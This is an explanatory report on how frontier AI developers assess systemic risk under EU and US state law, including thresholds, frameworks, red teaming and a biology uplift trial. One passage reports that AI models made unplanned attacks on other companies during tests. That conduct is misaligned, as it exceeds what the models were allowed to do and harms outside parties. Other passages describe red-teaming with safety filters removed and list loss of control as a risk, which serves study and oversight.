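# Systemic-risk assessment by frontier AI developers, and who sees the results

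## Who holds the evidence, and which rules ask for it

Systemic-risk assessment means finding out whether an advanced AI model could cause society-wide harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting outside its developer's control. The companies that build these models do most of this work themselves. EU law has required them to do so since August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws. Under these laws, the companies must also publish some of their findings and give others to government offices that keep them confidential.

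Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their most capable models are called frontier models. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators mostly used the number of arithmetic operations performed in training as a stand-in.

The company that earns money from a frontier model also designs the tests for its dangers, runs them, judges the results and decides much of what to publish. One practical reason is that even a well-funded outside tester starts with less evidence than the developer, unless the developer grants more access. Before a release, only the developer's staff and the people they let in can use the model. After a release, outsiders can question it, but usually with its safeguards switched on, so they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone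 who got round those safeguards. The developer also holds the records of how customers use the model.

The drawback is that a bad result can delay a product, and the people reading the result are the ones who would bear that delay. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) cited assessments that found almost none of the leading companies had defined how much risk was acceptable. That left each company wide discretion at the moment of release, when commercial pressure is strongest. This argument about incentives doesn't show that any particular company buried a finding, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether one had.

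### Evaluations, frameworks and system cards

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what happens when people use it. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that produces a score. In red teaming, testers try to get dangerous help or bad behaviour out of the model. A human uplift study gives the same task to one group with the model and another without it, and measures how much better the first group does.

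A developer needs a safety framework as well as a score to decide whether to release a model. The framework is a standing document that sets out how the developer assesses risks and what it will do at each level of risk. It might state, for example, that once a model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, the company will release it only with certain safeguards in place. The company writes down its limits before it sees the results, which makes the limits harder to relax when a launch is near.

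When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model and its safety tests. System cards can be long and contain a lot of evidence, but each company writes about its own product, and readers have no direct way of knowing which tests it ran but left out of the card.

### From promises to statutes

Frontier developers first made these disclosures under voluntary commitments, which no regulator could fine them for breaking. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would have their models tested inside and outside the company before release and would report publicly on what the models could and could not do. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies went further and agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also agreed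 not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The promises had some effect. California's legislature acknowledged this in the opening findings of its frontier AI law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025. According to AGORA's copy of the bill, the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislature later adopted nearly the same finding. CSET cited a review that supported this complaint, in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

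SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, which was previously voluntary. The framework must cover ten subjects, from the thresholds for dangerous capability to the security of unreleased models, but the act does not set the thresholds. A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it does so. It may change the framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

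The act gives developers some reason to write vaguely, because a company is less likely to breach a framework that commits it to little. Publication gives them a reason to be specific, since rivals, journalists and investors can compare a vague framework with a better one. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how closely those readers look.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts the duty to manage risk directly on the company. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so a separate code of practice supplies it.

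In the United States, states have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress has not. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's law in July 2026, the Daily Herald quoted him as saying that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which the president directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, and New York and Illinois both enacted their laws after it. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a federal statute could still displace much of the regulation described below.

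### The rules on 4 December 2026

The three state laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model, or started to, and had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, including its affiliates' revenue. The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and does not depend on revenue.

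| Instrument | Who is covered | Date in force | Receiving body | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market; the Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026. **Not yet due** for models released before 2 August 2025, which have until 2 August 2027 | AI Office of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
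| The Code (Safety and Security chapter) | Providers of such models that choose to sign | Published 10 July 2025; voluntary | AI Office | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); fuller duties for those with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | **Not yet in force:** 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
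| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | **Not yet in force:** 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

SB 53 sets no starting date, so under California's general rule it took effect on January 1, 2026. In the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, order a recall or take other enforcement steps until August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to that month. They came from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises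 these models. The EU also postponed some of its AI rules in 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the amending regulation mainly moved the deadlines for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models were not postponed.

New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the state's law in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026. The main changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The changes also replaced a definition of a large developer based on computing power with the $500 million revenue test.

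The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, still provides for a public register of large frontier developers, which California's SB 53 does not. From January, such a developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement identifying the company, its owners and its contacts, and has paid its share of the new office's costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Illinois will do the same under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Without such a list, outsiders in California have to work out which companies SB 53 covers from estimates of computing power and revenue.

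Illinois also goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they comply with the act's framework and transparency requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as the first such mandate in any state.

Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three statutes together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers run the same models in these states as in the rest of the country. That seems right for the definitions and the published documents. It is less true of the confidential material, which will go to an emergency-services office in one state, a financial regulator in another and a homeland-security agency in the third. These agencies have very different staff and ways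 of working, and none was created to regulate AI.

The penalties differ far more between Europe and America than among the states. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. Repeated violations would add up, but a single state fine is very small for a company of that size. In all three states, the civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers, although a company below the revenue line that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report and notify the state of critical safety incidents. If the state laws change behaviour, publicity and the risk of a lawsuit by the Attorney General will matter more than the size of the fine.

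### Who signed the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail that the AI Act leaves out. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" below) for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

Signing is voluntary, and Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes that the Code creates no binding obligations of its own. A company that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but it still has to show that it followed the Code. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance.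 CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence as proof of compliance. That is probably too strong, because the AI Act keeps the phrase for formal European technical standards.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that there were some 26 signatories when the European Commission announced the first ones on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and smaller European firms. The total overstates how many companies the Code affects, because many of the smaller firms train nothing near the systemic-risk threshold and have no obligations under it.

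xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. It must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is absent from the list, and so are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

A developer that has not signed the Code but has a systemic-risk model on the EU market still owes the same four duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, and must persuade the Commission that its own methods fulfil them. It may choose those methods freely, but it has to explain them from scratch. CSET expects the Code to indicate the depth and rigour that regulators will look for in any alternative. If so, the Code matters even to the companies that rejected it, though how much depends on how the AI Office treats its first non-signatories.

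The European and American rules follow the same sequence. Legislators have done much of the work of defining which harms count. The developer tests for those harms, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and reports part of the result to the public, a government office or both. Outsiders may then check the report, and a regulator or an attorney general can enforce the law against a company that fell short. Both checking and enforcement depend heavily on what the developer has recorded and handed over.

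## What counts as a systemic risk

Economists used the term "systemic risk" in banking long before lawmakers applied it to AI. In finance it means the danger that one failure spreads through the whole system. For example, a bank defaults, its creditors cannot pay their own debts, and frightened customers withdraw their money from healthy banks. The links between institutions matter more than the size of the first loss. The EU's AI Act keeps part of this meaning, because it covers harm that can spread at scale, but it adds the condition that the risk must come from the abilities of the most advanced AI models.

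The American state laws use a different term, catastrophic risk, and define it by the number of people hurt or the value of property lost. A developer that offers the same model in Europe and California therefore has to assess some harms under one law but not the other.

### The three conditions in EU law

The legal definition stands in the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of the Commission's online edition of the AI Act. A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

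- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The harm can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer, through the companies that build products on its model, to the people who use them.

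Most of the exclusions come from the condition about capabilities, which is relative to the state of the field. A model that led the field in 2024 may be unremarkable two years later. Read literally, the definition would then no longer cover it, even though its capabilities haven't changed. The European Commission's reason for letting the class change over time is that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since defenders can use the same generation of models to find and patch flaws. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because new vaccines and detection systems take years to build.

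"Specific to" is also ambiguous. It could mean strictly that the risk exists only because of frontier capabilities, or more loosely that those capabilities make an existing risk much worse. Almost no harm fully meets the strict definition, since people were building weapons, hacking computers and spreading propaganda before AI. But the looser definition covers nearly any harm that a better model could make worse.

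The Act's preamble takes a fairly broad view of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives as examples major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also mentions weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or community. That last example is the closest to the financial meaning. Recitals create no duties of their own, but they help courts to interpret EU law, so a developer can't safely ignore the list.

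### Which models the law covers

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act gives two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. A model usually qualifies by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

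Engineers usually estimate the number of operations needed to train a standard language model as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just above the 10^25 threshold. The legal total also includes fine-tuning and the computing power the developer uses to generate artificial training data, unless that data is publicly accessible.

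Compute is a crude measure of danger, but unlike a test score, it can be estimated before the model exists. The European Commission expects developers to make this estimate before they start a large training run. Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes the threshold or they know that it will.

A developer can rebut the presumption with evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it notifies the developer. Good safeguards generally don't take a model out of the class. In the Commission's view, a model that would help with a cyberattack if someone removed its safeguards still presents a systemic risk, even if the safeguards make that risk acceptable. This seems right, because otherwise a developer could escape the duty to test its safeguards by asserting that they work.

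For now, the Commission treats every version that a developer derives from the same large initial training run as one model, whatever name the company sells it under. This spares developers a dispute over each update, but the Commission accepts that the grace period for models released before August 2025 may therefore still cover a product launched today. Outsiders often can't tell whether it does, because that may depend on unpublished details of the training.

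A public list would settle many such questions. *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Its *General FAQ* covers classification, notification and how to contest them, but doesn't mention a list. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, citing an internal document, that the Commission had also given low priority to rules on the criteria for designating a model. So for now, the compute threshold probably determines which models count as having systemic risk in nearly all cases.

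### Objections to the compute threshold

Some of the sharpest criticism of the threshold came from the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. The threshold fit that assumption when it covered only a handful of models, but they cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider thresholds based on capability.

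The definition changes as the best models improve, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until someone amends it. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the official text of July 2026 still contains the original figure. California's higher threshold excludes more of the trailing models, but it is also fixed.

The threshold may also catch too little. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training, as the European Commission's *Recital 111* acknowledges, so a model below the threshold may eventually match one that was above it. The Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that smaller models might pose systemic risks through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks.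 The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) similarly acknowledge that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law.

Both objections can be true. A single compute threshold will include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and moving it reduces one error but increases the other. Raising the threshold makes sense only if the Commission is prepared to designate dangerous models below it, so the low priority it gave to the designation criteria is hard to defend. It does have research to draw on. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) describes six reports by the Commission's research arm, on subjects including compute thresholds and the use of reach as a criterion.

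### How the Code turns the definition into a list

A company that knows its model is in the class still has to work out which risks to assess. Appendix 1 of the Code, in the European Commission's published text, starts from five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. These types overlap and together cover almost any harm a government might worry about, so the Code adds characteristics that separate a systemic risk from an ordinary one.

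Three of the characteristics are essential, and they repeat the conditions in the Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and the impact can spread at scale. Six more contribute to the judgement without deciding it:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities, or emerges only at the frontier.
- It grows with the number of people the model reaches.
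- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- Its effects are very hard or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause harm out of proportion to their number.

If growing with capability is only a contributing characteristic of a systemic risk, the essential condition presumably requires something more, which favours the strict reading of "specific to". Recital 110 supports the looser reading, since it describes systemic risks in general as increasing with capability and reach. The Code says that in cases of doubt, companies should interpret the appendix in good faith, in light of how probable and how severe the harm is.

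The drafters did not leave everything to interpretation. They specified four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to build or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power grids or hospitals.
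- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Beyond these four, each signatory compiles its own list of possible risks and decides which of them are systemic. The Code gives many examples to draw on, including public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The company has to consider such risks, but it can leave one out of the detailed testing that follows if it concludes that the risk lacks an essential characteristic of a systemic risk. It has to assess the four specified risks regardless of its own view of them.

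### The American test

SB 53 leaves less to judgement. A catastrophic risk, in the words of the California Legislature, is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must have done at least one of the following:

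- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The act also excludes some risks. A model's output does not count if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Lawful federal government activity is excluded too, as is harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

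The act's wording on cyberattacks leaves a large gap. If criminals use a model to find weaknesses in a hospital network and write the code to exploit them, but choose the target and direct the attack themselves, the model has not acted without human oversight, so on a plain reading the act doesn't treat this as a catastrophic risk, however many patients die. The Code covers it because its cyber category concerns attacks that a model enables, whether or not a person directs them.

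Attacks that a model carries out by itself fit the listed causes much better. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted in 2026 that their software had made unplanned attacks on other companies during test runs. Such conduct is a catastrophic risk under the act only if a similar episode could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion.

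### Four hazards under both tests

Working through examples shows how far the two definitions diverge.

| Hazard | EU AI Act and the Code | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Always assessed | Covered, if the help is expert-level and the possible harm is large enough |
| Mass political manipulation | Always assessed | Not covered |
| Widespread emotional dependence on chatbots | The developer decides; arguable | Not covered |
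| Discrimination in hiring | The developer decides; probably not systemic on the strict reading | Not covered |

**Help with a biological weapon.** Both laws cover a model that could guide someone with little training through the production of a dangerous pathogen. The results would differ only in borderline cases, such as a weaker model that can do no more than gather published material into a clear guide. Under the Code, the question is whether the guide significantly lowers the barriers for an attacker, which it might. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that the information was already public. That argument would depend on whether the public material was "substantially similar" to what the model provides, because scientific papers are a poor substitute for a tutor who can explain why an experiment failed.

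**Mass political manipulation.** Before an election, a campaign uses a model to hold millions of personalised conversations with voters who don't know they are talking to a machine. This is close to the Code's description of harmful manipulation. SB 53 does not cover it, because a distorted election is neither an injury nor a loss of property. Even if riots followed and killed 60 people, the act would not apply, because the campaign's staff directed the persuasion and the model neither supplied a weapon nor escaped anyone's control.

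**Emotional dependence.** Suppose that many people come to rely on chatbots for company, withdraw from their friends and stop looking for help when they need it. How often this happens is an empirical question. The Code includes public mental health among the examples that a company has to consider, and its conditions on impact and spread look easy to meet for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The link to frontier capabilities is harder to establish. People can become attached to quite simple chatbots, so a developer could say that the risk isn't specific to its most advanced model. A critic could reply that a model with a long memory, a natural voice and a talent for persuasion creates a different degree of attachment. Both seem to be reasonable readings of the text.

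California's act gives a clearer answer because it applies its threshold to each incident separately. If dependence contributed to one extra death a year for every ten million users, a billion users would mean 100 deaths a year, about twice the threshold. The act still wouldn't cover them, because they would be 100 separate incidents and none would involve a listed cause.

**Discrimination in hiring.** An employer uses a model to rank applicants, and the model gives women or older people lower scores. Recital 110 mentions harmful bias, and the Commission's 2024 questions and answers gave discrimination at scale as an example of systemic risk. Simpler software can discriminate too, so this is the hardest of the four cases to tie to frontier models. The better argument for including it resembles the financial idea of systemic risk. If thousands of employers rely on the same model, an applicant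 whom it wrongly rejects once may be rejected everywhere, whereas the prejudices of thousands of separate managers would vary. SB 53 leaves discrimination to other laws.

The results differ because California's definition focuses on disasters whose harm can be counted afterwards, while the European definition also covers harm to rights and institutions. The European definition is narrower in another way, since it includes only harm that comes from frontier AI.

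### The dispute over breadth

One argument for a narrow definition is that few people at the companies and the AI Office can test for weapons knowledge or loss of control, and every added subject takes up some of their time. The Code's chairs wanted the Commission to declare, as an enforcement priority, that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capability. California's legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

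Slow harms are also harder to test for before release. A developer can score a model on laboratory problems or hacking tasks, but it has no comparable test for a slow loss of trust in elections, which would depend on what millions of users and many other companies did later. This is a good reason to assess slow harms differently, but a weaker reason to leave them out, since manipulation is hard to test for too and the Code lists it among the four specified risks. The Code also requires companies to monitor their models after release, which is when a gradual harm would show up.

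Supporters of a narrow list can also point to other laws. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts job applications as a "high-risk" use, which has its own rules, and harmful manipulation by AI systems as a banned practice. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' well-being. Regulating hiring tools directly makes sense, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027, so they do not yet protect job applicants. Regulating a tool's supplier also does not guarantee that anyone examines bias that originates in a model many suppliers share.

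The case for a broad definition is strongest for harm that accumulates, because a definition built around single disasters can miss a series of small harms that together do as much damage. Dependence on one model might also leave hospitals, banks and public offices with the same weakness, so that one fault could disrupt all of them. That would be a textbook systemic risk in banking, whereas a bank supervisor would more naturally call a biological attack a catastrophe, even though it might kill far more people. Under the Code, chain reactions and irreversible change are only contributing characteristics, so neither makes a risk systemic without the connection to frontier capability.

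Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate how many companies have these duties from how many harms they must examine. The chairs' figure of 5 to 15 refers to companies, and the appendix they produced mentions mental health, the environment and the concentration of power. It is consistent to want very few developers to carry these duties and to want those few to examine a wide range of harms. The AI Act's text fits this position best, because it limits the class to frontier models and expressly names fundamental rights and society as a whole among the things at stake. The text does not support treating every harm from a frontier model as systemic, because the risk must be specific to what such models can do.

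In practice the four specified risks will probably dominate, because companies must assess them. The Commission has sent slightly different signals about the rest. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a European Commission press release, includes threats to fundamental rights alongside the four among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. But according to cash.ch, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, said in the autumn of 2026 that the risks were for now mainly in cybersecurity, with biological weapons a more serious worry for the future. Her remarks, unlike the press release, could support a company's choice to examine the four risks thoroughly and fundamental rights only briefly.

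## How developers identify risks and test for them

A company that follows the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it releases a model in the EU. In the European Commission's published text, Commitments 2 and 3 divide most of this work into seven steps:

1. List the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. Write scenarios in which each risk leads to harm.
3. Gather information from beyond the model, such as research papers and records of past incidents.
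4. Test the model.
5. Work out the path by which the model could cause the harm.
6. Estimate how probable and how severe the harm is.
7. Monitor the model after release.

The steps overlap, and the company may revisit its scenarios after a surprising test result. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it has fixed in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute.

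### From a list of risks to a scenario

The company begins with the Code's five broad types of risk and considers what it knows about its own model, similar models and past incidents. It then looks for possible sources of each risk, including the model's capabilities (what it can do, such as finding flaws in software), its propensities (what it tends to do, such as misleading users) and its circumstances. For example, a model with access to email and a bank account can do harm that the same model couldn't do in a plain chat window.

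Companies' public lists of risks differ, as two recent system cards show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). It also reports results on child safety, mental health and elections. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, assesses three "tracked categories" of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Manipulation is not among them, although it is one of the four risks that OpenAI must assess as a signatory of the Code. OpenAI may assess it in the confidential report that it gives the AI Office, so readers can't tell from the card whether it has done so.

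METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a sample for developers. It would commit a company that adopts it to explain in its model cards why it included or excluded each risk. This would partly address the problem that readers can see which risks a company tested but not which ones it considered and dropped.

A heading such as "cyber offence" is too vague to test, so the company has to write scenarios. In one, five criminals of ordinary skill might try to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. They would have to get into the network, spread through it, avoid the hospital's security staff and disable critical systems. Testers can find something to measure at each stage, and they can compare the model's abilities with those of the criminals in the scenario.

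Scenarios also help a company decide what it can leave out. METR's example excludes nuclear weapons from its weapons threshold because a model could not overcome the shortage of materials. It excludes radiological weapons because METR expects them to kill relatively few people. Anthropic separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. These choices keep testing manageable, but an error is hard to correct later because nobody will run the test that would have exposed it.

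Scenarios depend on many facts outside the model, such as how many groups want to attack hospitals and how quickly hospitals repair known flaws. To learn about these, the Code suggests literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and surveys of the public. It also suggests that companies look at what other models on the market can already do.

### Four kinds of evaluation

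The Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for behaviour nobody predicted. Most of the published evidence comes from four of the many methods it names.

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run, but they mainly measure knowledge, and a model may have seen the answers during training. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an experimental test OpenAI used to try to avoid that problem. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The model is unlikely to have memorised unpublished results, but with only 21 of them, a few lucky guesses could noticeably change the score.

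In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal that it has to work towards over many steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 each, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. This is much better evidence about the hospital scenario than a quiz on hacking, because the model had to choose its own moves and adapt when one failed.

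Red teaming often tests the safeguards as well as the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the outside organisation's tests of several variants of one model with different safeguards switched on. An early variant, tested with the separate filters for dangerous biology turned off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full safeguards had refused all along, so the weakness appeared only when the filters were off.

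Human uplift studies come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone misuse it to cause harm, but they are slow and expensive, so developers more often use question sets and ask experts to interpret the scores.

### Elicitation and validity

A model's score depends partly on how hard testers try to draw out its abilities, a process called elicitation. They may give the model more time to reason, better instructions or extra tools, or retrain it slightly so that it stops refusing. In Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns, for example, testers used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, since the ordinary version might have refused to take part. The variant did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1, another of the company's models.

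At a minimum, the Code requires testers to match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the scenario and to give the model the kind of tools and software it is likely to have in real use. If the criminals in the hospital scenario would spend weeks improving their prompts and tools, an afternoon of testing is not enough. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, a span of 15 weekdays counting both dates. It received updated versions partway through.

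Evaluations must also have internal and external validity. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself and not distorted by set-up errors, leaked answers or too few attempts. External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model would behave outside the test. A company must also make its results reproducible, for example by giving the AI Office enough data and code for someone else to repeat the work.

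Zero Energy shows the difference between internal and external validity. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more access to the internal network than the researchers had intended. This is a problem of internal validity because the test no longer measured the whole task that AISI had designed. External validity is limited because, as AISI warned, a real attacker would first have to get into the network and then avoid or outpace any security team watching it. The models' success therefore shows that they can carry out the middle of the hospital attack, but not whether they could begin it or how likely the criminals would be to go unnoticed.

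### A trial with 153 novices

Models outperform human experts on some biology benchmarks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

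The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together represented the practical skills for producing a virus. The staff who assessed their work did not know which group it came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three tasks at the core of the sequence. The researchers had registered this measure in advance, which kept them from choosing a more striking one afterwards.

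Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI models (6.6%). A difference of one person is not evidence that the models hindered people, and it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

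The secondary results suggested that AI access had a small benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, most notably one where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and at almost every intermediate step, more of its members got that far. Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI access could also have made success less likely.

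The models scored well on benchmarks but helped participants little. The participants' experience suggests this was partly because beginners, unlike experts, often can't notice a wrong answer and ask a better question. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The AI group's opinion of the models fell during the trial, while the other group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

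The trial may overstate or understate the danger. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. But the models date from mid-2025, and a determined attacker might be better at using them than a student with four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

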